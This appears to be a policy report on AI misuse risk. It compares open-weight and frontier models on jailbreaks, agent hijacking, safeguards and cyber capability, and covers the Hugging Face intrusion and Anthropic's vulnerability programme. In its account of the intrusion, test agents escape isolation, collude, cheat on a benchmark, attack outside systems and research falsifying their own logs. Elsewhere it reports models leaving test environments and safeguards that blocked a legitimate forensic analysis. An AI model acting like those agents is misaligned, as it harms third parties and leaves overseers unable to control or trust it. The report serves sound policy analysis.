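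CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. It still refused most of them when the evaluators used publicly known *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which had no stated harmful purpose, in up to 300 messages per task.

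The results of the two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2 responds mainly to whether a user states a harmful intention. An attacker has no reason to state one, so the ten exploit tasks are better evidence about real misuse than the 30 requests. But security researchers also build exploits from known flaws to learn which repairs are urgent, and a model that refuses these tasks as often as Opus 4.7 does is of little use to them.

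GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

GLM-5.2's best safety results were on *agent hijacking*, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document to make a model act against its own user. No publicly available attack worked on it. It withstood CAISI's automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed ones. One possible reason it did better on hijacking than on refusals is that customers will choose a model that protects them from hijacking, whereas refusals mostly protect other people. That would fit Nielsen's point that markets provide too little safety when the benefit goes to someone other than the buyer.

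CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as an ordinary user of the weights could, and ran the American models with the filters their customers get. The comparison therefore reflects what attackers can obtain, but it leaves out any protections Z.ai has on its own service.

Other open-weight models had no better safeguards. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, but the refusals hardly hindered the evaluators. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using techniques that failed against Claude.

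American open-weight models have similar weaknesses. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) found all three less safe than Claude Opus 4.8, including Nemotron, which is made by the American company NVIDIA. Ubicloud is a cloud provider and commissioned the study from another company, so it has an interest in the results.

### Grading the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, its staff used public documents and a questionnaire to gather evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Eight independent experts graded the companies in each area. The institute converted the grades into points,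 with 4 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged the six areas with equal weight. A company with five Bs and one D, for example, would score (5 × 3 + 1) / 6 = 2.67, which is a C+.

| Company | Score | Grade | First published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.67 | C+ | 2023 |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.31 | C+ | 2023 |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | 2.08 | C | 2024 |
| xAI (US) | 1.17 | D | 2025 |
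| Z.ai (China) | 1.12 | D | None by December 2025 |
| Meta (US) | 1.10 | D | 2025 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 1.02 | D | None by December 2025 |
| Alibaba (China) | 0.98 | D− | None by December 2025 |

xAI and Meta score much closer to the three Chinese companies than to Google DeepMind, so the divide isn't simply between the United States and China. Nor do the three companies at the top do well in absolute terms. None of the eight got higher than a D for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of AI systems at or above the human level.

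The index measures experts' opinions of companies' practices rather than the chance of a catastrophe, and companies that publish more give the experts more to credit. It doesn't include a grade for Moonshot, and it predates all the models tested above and Anthropic's February 2026 decision to make some of its commitments depend on what competitors do.

### Practice by practice

All five Western companies in the table have a safety framework. In Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai and 15 other companies agreed to publish theirs by a summit in February 2025. According to The Next Web, Z.ai still had none when it released GLM-5.2, sixteen months after that deadline. Chinese institutions can write such documents, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory has done. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports in detail how the laboratory applies its framework. But xAI and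 Meta each have a framework and score about the same as Z.ai, so publishing one is weak evidence of good safety practices.

**Testing before release.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually publish safety test results when they release a new model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety documentation about six weeks later. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's coding ability but, according to CAISI, reported no results for cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai skipped those tests or didn't publish the results.

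**Outside evaluation.** Governments now test followers' models as well as leaders', but the timing differs. AISI and CAISI have agreements with leading American developers that let them test some models before release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model became available to download. The Kimi K3 assessment came out on July 23, a few days before the planned release of the weights, so Moonshot still had time to change its plans. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot released the weights under a custom license. The license gives Moonshot grounds to sue companies that break its terms, but it won't deter criminals. The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly covered only certain closed models that summer, which left out open-weight models, even though these can't be recalled once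 released.

**Monitoring.** In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, a few of them successfully. The company noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the targets. Google has also reported on state-backed hackers who used Gemini. Z.ai and Moonshot can monitor their own services in the same way, but not the copies of their models that other people run.

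**Incident disclosure.** OpenAI described how GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized steps outside the test network during a British cyber evaluation. UK AISI disclosed an incident in its own testing and in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorized attack there. In July 2025, xAI publicly explained why Grok had posted antisemitic messages. According to The Next Web (2026), Kimi K3 also left a test environment and reached the open internet, but the report came from Frontier Security, the company testing it. Companies that disclose more incidents would look more dangerous in a count of published ones, so having few published incidents is not evidence of safety.

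Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are ahead of the followers on these five practices, though xAI, also an American developer with closed models, has been careless. This comparison is not enough to quantify the difference in risk. No catastrophe is known to have involved GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, but misuse could easily go unnoticed because nobody monitors private copies.

### Safeguards that depend on access

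Even a follower that adopted all of these practices would lose most of its safeguards by publishing the weights. The table compares a model on its developer's service with one that a user has downloaded:

| Safeguard | On the developer's service | On the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Active | Active until someone removes them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | Only if the user installs them |
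| Monitoring for misuse | The developer can inspect activity | The developer sees nothing |
| Bans | The developer can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Repairs | One update reaches everybody | Old copies stay in use |
| Withdrawal | The developer can shut the model down | Copies remain available |

Refusals are the only item in the table that comes with the downloaded model, and they are a weak protection because anyone who has the weights can change the model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models without refusals. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This safeguard is part of the downloaded model too, but UK AISI found that further training may undo it in protein models.

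In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with and without their safeguards, at sizes from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. They tested the models' knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The gap between the two versions widened as the models got larger, because small models have little dangerous ability for refusals to block. Tests that leave refusals in place will therefore increasingly understate the danger as open-weight models improve.

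Releasing a model's weights also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a developer discovers six months after release that its closed model gives real help in making a pathogen, it can add a filter that day and search its records for people who asked. With public weights, it can publish a warning, but that would also tell attackers what to look for. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it conceded that it would have no control over how people modify or use the model once the weights were out, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

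A developer of open-weight models therefore has to make its safety decision before release, with the evidence available then. Meta's 2025 framework accordingly commits the company not to release a model that it rates as high-risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes a tiered system for the whole field, in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release each model. Somebody would still have to enforce such a system on developers that see no reason to join.

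### The case for open weights

Closed models aren't secure either. Far.ai, another safety nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces such jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness once it learns of it, but fixing one barely helps if hundreds exist. Until the developer notices, a closed model may be little harder to misuse than Kimi K3 for someone who knows a working jailbreak. In that case, the advantage of a closed model is that its developer can monitor use and ban users, which only helps if the developer does so.

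Open weights also have benefits that closed models can't offer. AISI notes that an organization can run such a model without sending data to the developer, and can rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, says that some providers give special access to researchers who study defense, but that academics studying offensive capabilities find it much harder to get.

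Defenders already depend on these models. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems that summer, commercial American models refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so the company used GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face employs AI engineers and most hospitals don't.

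Other companies have tried to add protection from outside the model. Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight filter that checks text and images against written rules. A business can use it to keep customers from misusing a chatbot based on GLM-5.2, but attackers who run GLM-5.2 themselves won't install it.

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face thinks the debate focuses too much on the model. He says an AI agent's safety increasingly depends on the system around it, including what it has permission to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. Securing that system is a good way to prevent accidents, because the person running the agent wants to avoid them, but it helps less against deliberate misuse, where that person is the attacker.

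Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions can keep capable models from spreading. He argues that once comparable models are freely available, limiting American developers won't stop malicious users elsewhere and will leave the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies. Seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. But Stoica's argument depends on the freely available models already being comparable in capability, not just popular. In July 2026, the best closed models could use about half of ExploitBench's browser flaws to take full control of the target, while the best open-weight model the institutes had tested could not do this with any of them.

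## The Hugging Face intrusion: danger at the frontier or behind it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for the public to download. No person had told them to. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so keeping it from the public did not prevent the harm. Hugging Face investigated the break-in with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model several months behind the frontier.

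A leading developer's system therefore did the damage, and a follower's model helped clean it up. Some people who worry about AI catastrophes expect them to start at the frontier, as this incident did. Others expect the risk to be greatest later, when many people have the same capability and few use safeguards.

### What happened

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when agents found flaws in shared internal software during the training of new research models. The flaws let them exchange messages and reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. One of its teams noticed some of this in late May, but the staff who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They repaired the flaws they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

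One of these tests was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve hidden data to prove the attack worked. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks turned out to be impossible. Many agents looked for a way to cheat instead of giving up.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes what the agents did next. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They soon worked out how to generate the right answers, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could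 not have improved their scores. Some agents called the break-in unethical in their written reasoning and took no part. Others recognized that it went beyond their task but joined anyway.

The agents obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20, so the victim noticed the attack before the developer did. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software.

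Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the attack from over 17,000 recorded events using commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that GLM-5.2, running on the company's own machines, then helped it finish in hours an analysis that usually takes days. Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Still, the safeguards hindered its investigation, and OpenAI had reduced them for the agents that carried out the attack.

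### The case for the frontier

New abilities appear first in the leading developers' models, so an accident that requires such an ability will probably happen there first. The incident fits this pattern. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same findings, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the unreleased research model.

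The first developer to reach a given level of capability also has the least warning. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws to escape. A developer that reaches the same level a year later can read OpenAI's report, repair those flaws and watch for agents that communicate without permission.

Loss of control may also require the strongest system available. To stay out of human control for long, a system has to defeat the people and software that monitor it, and an older model would face defenders with better tools than its own. Loss of control would also be unusually dangerous on the leading developer's computers, because a system that secretly controlled them could run many copies of itself and interfere with the training of its successors. The July agents were not trying to do this. But they researched ways to falsify the records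 of their own actions, which developers rely on to notice misbehavior, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The incident is weaker evidence that frontier systems already outmatch the best monitoring. OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of many of its agents at the time, but not in these tests. It says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had improved that system with hindsight, so the July version might have caught less. In later experiments, the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If these claims are right, ordinary carelessness was a large part of the cause, and a follower could be careless in the same way. METR did not check the claims, because OpenAI's safeguards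 were outside the scope of its investigation. METR's researchers spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

Before this investigation, METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The problem is therefore not limited to OpenAI. These incidents don't show that it is less common among developers behind the frontier, however, because outsiders rarely see those developers' internal tests.

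### The case for the followers

The opposite argument is that a model capable enough to be dangerous stays dangerous after better models exist. A pathogen is just as deadly then, so the ability to help create one is most dangerous later, when thousands of people can use it without the first developer's safeguards.

Suppose each holder of such a capability has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. With three holders, the yearly risk is 0.03%. With 5,000 independent holders, it is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 39%. The first developer could be many times more dangerous than any single follower and still contribute little to the total risk.

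OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that many other models, including open ones, would soon have comparable capabilities and that people might use them for deliberate attacks. Government testers measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models on cyber tasks. At that pace, a comparable open-weight model would arrive between November 2026 and February 2027. It could take longer, because the testers compared released models and OpenAI's research model was never released.

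Someone who thinks the main risk is at the frontier can answer that defenders will have something better by then. That is enough if harm scales with a model's capability relative to the defenders', but not if it scales with absolute capability.

### Absolute and relative capability

A simple model shows the difference. Let L be the number of months by which an attacker's system trails the frontier, and r the number of months a defender takes to put frontier-level protection into use. The attacker is then ahead of the defender by

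r − L months.

A negative result means that the defender is ahead. The adoption times below are invented, and six months is roughly the open-weight lag:

| Defender | At the frontier (L = 0) | Open-weight model (L = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank that adopts new protection in one month | Attacker ahead by 1 month | Defender ahead by 5 months |
| Hospital that takes a year | Attacker ahead by 12 months | Attacker ahead by 6 months |
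| Anyone, if no protection exists | Attacker always ahead | Attacker always ahead |

A single frontier system is more dangerous than a single older model because it is ahead of every defender. For a well-defended bank, the danger passes before the capability spreads. A hospital is still exposed six months later, when far more people have the model, so its total risk may be highest then. If no protection exists, the risk depends on the model's absolute capability rather than its age, and it rises with every new holder.

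The model assumes that a month of progress helps attack and defense equally, but an attacker may need to find only one weakness, while the defender has to repair them all. The model also treats access as the only obstacle to an attack, though most people with a capable AI system have no wish to attack anyone.

The same reasoning applies to losing control of an AI system. The defender is then the developer, and r is the time it takes to apply the best available monitoring to its own models. In July OpenAI was monitoring many of its other agents, but not the ones in these tests. A follower might train an equally capable model a year later and have no such monitoring, so it could lose control of the model even though the model is behind the frontier.

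### What attackers have used

Attackers misuse closed frontier models too. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that used Claude against about 30 organizations. Almost a year later, *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), a report by the American security company CrowdStrike, described a larger campaign by the Chinese group Vapor Panda. In the 11 days from October 17, the group targeted over 200 organizations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defense and semiconductor companies. It used DeepSeek and a second, unidentified commercial model, running them through ARTEX, a program that gives AI agents hacking tools and divides the work among them.

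Estimates of how many attacks succeeded vary widely. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports about 140 compromised targets, including cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers got in. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside the networks of nine organizations, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasize the larger number.

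The campaign was novel for its speed. According to CrowdStrike, human hackers typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while the agents could exceed 1,500. Adam Meyers, who leads the company's work on attackers, said the methods themselves were not new and that organizations could still detect and stop them. *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*, in the Greek newspaper Proto Thema, reports that the attackers used digital keys from a 2022 file at one unnamed Greek government body, which had probably never replaced the keys. A defender that hasn't replaced its keys in four years is exposed to attackers using a model six months behind the frontier, and perhaps even one two years behind.

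AI also made the campaign cheap. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens. In AISI's network tests, a run of up to 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus. At those rates, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $17 with V4-Pro and $1,190 with Opus. A government could easily afford either price for each of 200 targets, so open-weight models make a bigger difference to small criminal groups. The actual cost is unknown, partly because the group may have run models on its own computers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

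The campaign doesn't show what open-weight models can do by themselves. ARTEX's documentation suggests it can also connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and the second model in the campaign may have been a closed one. Vapor Panda was already a skilled group, and a human operator directed the agents. Rohit Nambiar, who co-wrote a Google report on ARTEX, said there was no evidence yet of attackers running fully autonomous campaigns. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without human direction, but that attack was accidental and used a frontier model.

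CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month ended. Part of this increase may be because the attacks are easier to detect, since ARTEX leaves its name in files and accounts. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, as copies of a withdrawn open-weight model would.

A count of known cases can't show whether open or closed models cause more harm. Anthropic could see what its customers did with Claude, but no developer sees what people do with a downloaded model. Victims often can't tell which kind of model was used against them. When Hugging Face first disclosed its intrusion, it did not know whether the attacker was using a closed or open-weight model.

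These campaigns are also limited evidence about catastrophe. Both were espionage, in which attackers usually want to stay unnoticed and keep the target working. They show that a state-backed group can use AI to enter many badly maintained networks at once, but not that anyone could shut down a country's power grid or hospitals, which would take different skills and a willingness to cause mass harm. Low-skilled attackers may have that willingness, and Google's researchers had seen several groups, including extortion gangs, using ARTEX since late August.

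### Biology

A fixed danger threshold is most plausible in biology, because producing a vaccine against a new disease and giving it to billions of people takes far longer than patching software.

It is uncertain whether AI models can help amateurs cause a pandemic. A randomized trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026, tested how much models from mid-2025 helped with laboratory biology. On the main measure of success, those with AI help did not do significantly better than those without it. The trial is stronger evidence about real ability than a written test, because a model can answer questions about an experiment that its user still can't carry out. The result also suggests that a lack of laboratory skill was an obstacle for beginners at the time.

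A trial of this size can miss a substantial effect. If 10% of unaided novices succeeded and AI help doubled that to 20%, a trial with about 76 people in each group would produce a statistically significant difference only about four times in ten. The result therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

Even a small increase in the chance of success could matter when the result is a catastrophe. If AI help raised that chance from 0.1% to 0.2%, a trial of 153 people couldn't detect the difference, but 10,000 attempts would produce about 20 successes instead of 10. The real number of attempts would be lower, because very few people want to cause a pandemic. But those who try may have scientific training or months to practice, and a trial of novices can't measure how much AI would help them.

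The trial also can't show what the stronger models of late 2026 add. The next trial will also lag behind the newest models, because recruiting participants, running the experiments and publishing the results takes months. By then, copies of any open-weight model that turned out to help would already be in circulation.

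## Claude Mythos Preview: using a lead for defense

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to organizations that maintain important software, hoping they would fix the software's flaws before attackers had a similar model. It didn't plan to release the model to the public. By November, Claude models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and its maintainers had patched 629.

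OpenAI withheld GPT-2 mainly to give the field time for discussion, whereas with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a specific task for defenders and published enough figures to show their progress.

### Who received the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It argued that other developers would soon have similar capabilities, and that some might not be committed to using them safely.

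Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had fixed 22 security flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found. With Mythos Preview, it fixed 271 in a single release, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the model and better techniques for directing models and filtering out their mistakes. A few months earlier, most AI-written bug reports had sounded plausible but were wrong, and maintainers had needed a long time to check them.

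### Found, reported and patched

After about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the partners' software and other important programs, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check most of these findings, because software companies usually keep a flaw private for up to 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch. Anthropic also didn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

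Anthropic's findings in open-source software are better documented. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of them, and Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the dashboard's first figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
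| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500, even though the share with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched a little over three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

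Most of the candidates are probably real. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 by November and confirmed 94% of them. Nobody outside Anthropic had examined the remaining tens of thousands, though the company had sent some of those directly to maintainers.

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has been more skeptical. A week after the launch, it found 40 public vulnerability records credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which mentioned Glasswing. It was too early for this to prove much, since most findings were still private. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, repeated the check for VulnCheck almost five months into the project. The dashboard then listed 421 patched flaws, but Anthropic's detailed ledger showed only 202, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two. Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as high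 or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Headline counts of severe flaws that rely on Claude's ratings are therefore probably too high.

Patching open-source projects is also difficult because many depend on volunteers. By contrast, companies using Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.7 to scan their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, without having to explain each one to somebody else and wait for an answer.

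### How long the lead lasted

The lead over other top developers was short on one test and longer on another. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the British AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one of them, a 32-step attack on a company network, within weeks. However, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was still much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack. Several early tests did not show this gap because both models scored near the maximum.

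OpenAI had probably closed that gap by August. Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored above Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in results that Axios reported, and GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests.

The lead over open-weight models matters more for misuse, and its length depends on the skill:

- Finding flaws spread first. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 had matched leading American models in tests of vulnerability discovery and security investigations by two outside companies. That was under three months after Glasswing began, though the comparison apparently wasn't with Mythos Preview.
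- Building browser exploits took almost five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and planned to publish its weights two weeks later, 143 days after the launch of Glasswing.
- Cyber skills as a whole took longer. On Epoch AI's broader index, GLM-5.3 only reached the level of closed models from six or seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview existed publicly. On that measure the lead outlasted GLM-5.3. By December it was eight months old, unless a later open-weight model had ended it.

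These figures are measured from the public announcement, but some partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so they had a little more time.

### The defender's chain

UK AISI calls the interval before open-weight models catch up a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act. To benefit from it, defenders have to complete five steps:

1. Find the flaw.
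2. Report it to whoever maintains the software, after checking that it's real.
3. Fix it without breaking anything else.
4. Distribute the fixed version.
5. Install it on every affected computer.

A flaw stays open until the last step, so the relevant time is

T = t(find) + t(report) + t(fix) + t(distribute) + t(install),

and the defender needs T to be shorter than the lag of the attacker's model. Mythos Preview mainly shortened the first term. Anthropic wrote in May that people's capacity to check, report and repair flaws had become the bottleneck, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

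It also said that severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average. This is probably too optimistic, because only 75 of the 530 severe flaws it had reported were patched by then, and the average leaves out slower repairs that were still unfinished.

Suppose it takes 60 days for someone to check and report a flaw, 14 days to fix it, 19 days to release the fix, and 42 days for users to install the update. That totals 135 days, eight fewer than defenders had before GLM-5.3, so they would have to find the flaw within about the first eight days for users to be protected in time.

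Installing a patch is often the slowest step in fixing a flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies test patches first to avoid crashes, and that many patches require them to shut systems down. Most attacks already use known flaws that the victims haven't patched. After testing Mythos Preview, UK AISI advised organizations to concentrate on basics such as regular updates, access controls and keeping logs. These help even against flaws that nobody has found yet.

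### When a fix helps the attacker

Open-source developers usually publish a fix in their code before users receive the new version. Anyone can read the change in the meantime and try to work out what was wrong. Security researchers call this interval the *patch gap*.

In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), working with colleagues at Epoch AI, reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could turn published but unshipped Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files from the computer, possibly including saved passwords. The model succeeded against all six versions tested, which covered every release current between September 17 and October 26, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026).

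Each attack took 12 to 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The attacks used a flaw that wasn't public, which the model found again each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159, released on October 27. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, so the result doesn't extend to every browser.

The study implies that a defender who completes the first three steps quickly and the last two slowly can leave people worse off than before. Until step 3, a flaw may be known only to its finder. Publishing the fix reveals it to attackers, and the flaw is then more dangerous until users install the update. This is a problem for Glasswing because every fix that a leading model makes possible also gives a hint to attackers using weaker ones. An attacker with GLM-5.3 doesn't need to match Mythos Preview at finding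 flaws if the fixes point them out.

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads updates automatically and only needs a restart. Even so, Anthropic found a median of 19 days between a fix and its release for the 18 patches it studied. Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of those patches. For companies' own systems, the delay can be weeks or months.

Mozilla had recently started releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of roughly monthly. If it shipped every fix in the next weekly update, an attacker who needed 12 to 48 hours would on average have two or three days to use the result, instead of more than two weeks. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla also plans, in response to the study, to publish some related fixes at different times. An attacker who needs two flaws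 would then be less likely to have clues to both at once. Mozilla already keeps some tests private until the update is out, because they can reveal how to trigger a flaw.

For years Mozilla had aimed to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. That no longer worked for Firefox in September and October, when attacks cost $1,000 per release.

### Does more investment favor the attacker or the defender?

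In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla claimed that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". It argued that attackers have always had an advantage when flaws are hard to find, because they need only one and can spend months looking for it, but that defenders could find every flaw if finding them became easy.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, had analyzed this question in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They asked what happens as both sides invest more in a technology, rather than whether the technology favors attack or defense. They concluded that investment often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a defender with only a few soldiers on a long border leaves gaps for an invader, but one with enough soldiers can cover all of it.

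A simplified version for software shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds a given flaw with probability p. The defender repairs what it finds. The number of flaws known only to the attacker is then on average 100 × p × (1 − p):

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

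Better tools for both sides increase the risk to the defender until each side finds half of the flaws, then reduce it. Even when each side finds 99% of them, the attacker has a 63% chance of knowing at least one flaw that the defender missed, so browsers still need several layers of protection.

A lead helps the defender. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender's model finds 90 of them while the attacker's finds 50. If the two models find flaws independently, the defender will have missed only about five of the attacker's 50. But the attacker can still use all 50 against computers without the repairs installed.

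It's unclear how far along this curve software has come. In November, OpenAI's restricted model GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated critical, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. Several generations of leading models had already searched Firefox. GPT-6 Cyber also wrote exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, while GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same tools. Some of the Firefox flaws may be in newly written code, but the supply of flaws doesn't look nearly used up.

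The independence assumption also matters, because if a weaker model could find only flaws that a stronger one also finds, a defender with the stronger model could in principle fix everything that an attacker with the weaker one might use. In the Firefox study, GLM-5.3 found a flaw that was still open after months of searching with stronger models, which is a small piece of evidence that weaker models can find flaws that stronger ones miss.

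### Buying time and choosing what to build

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has proposed planning around the lag. Her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She argues that because a given capability keeps getting cheaper, permanently preventing its spread would require increasingly intrusive controls over computing, so society should use the buffer to become more resilient.

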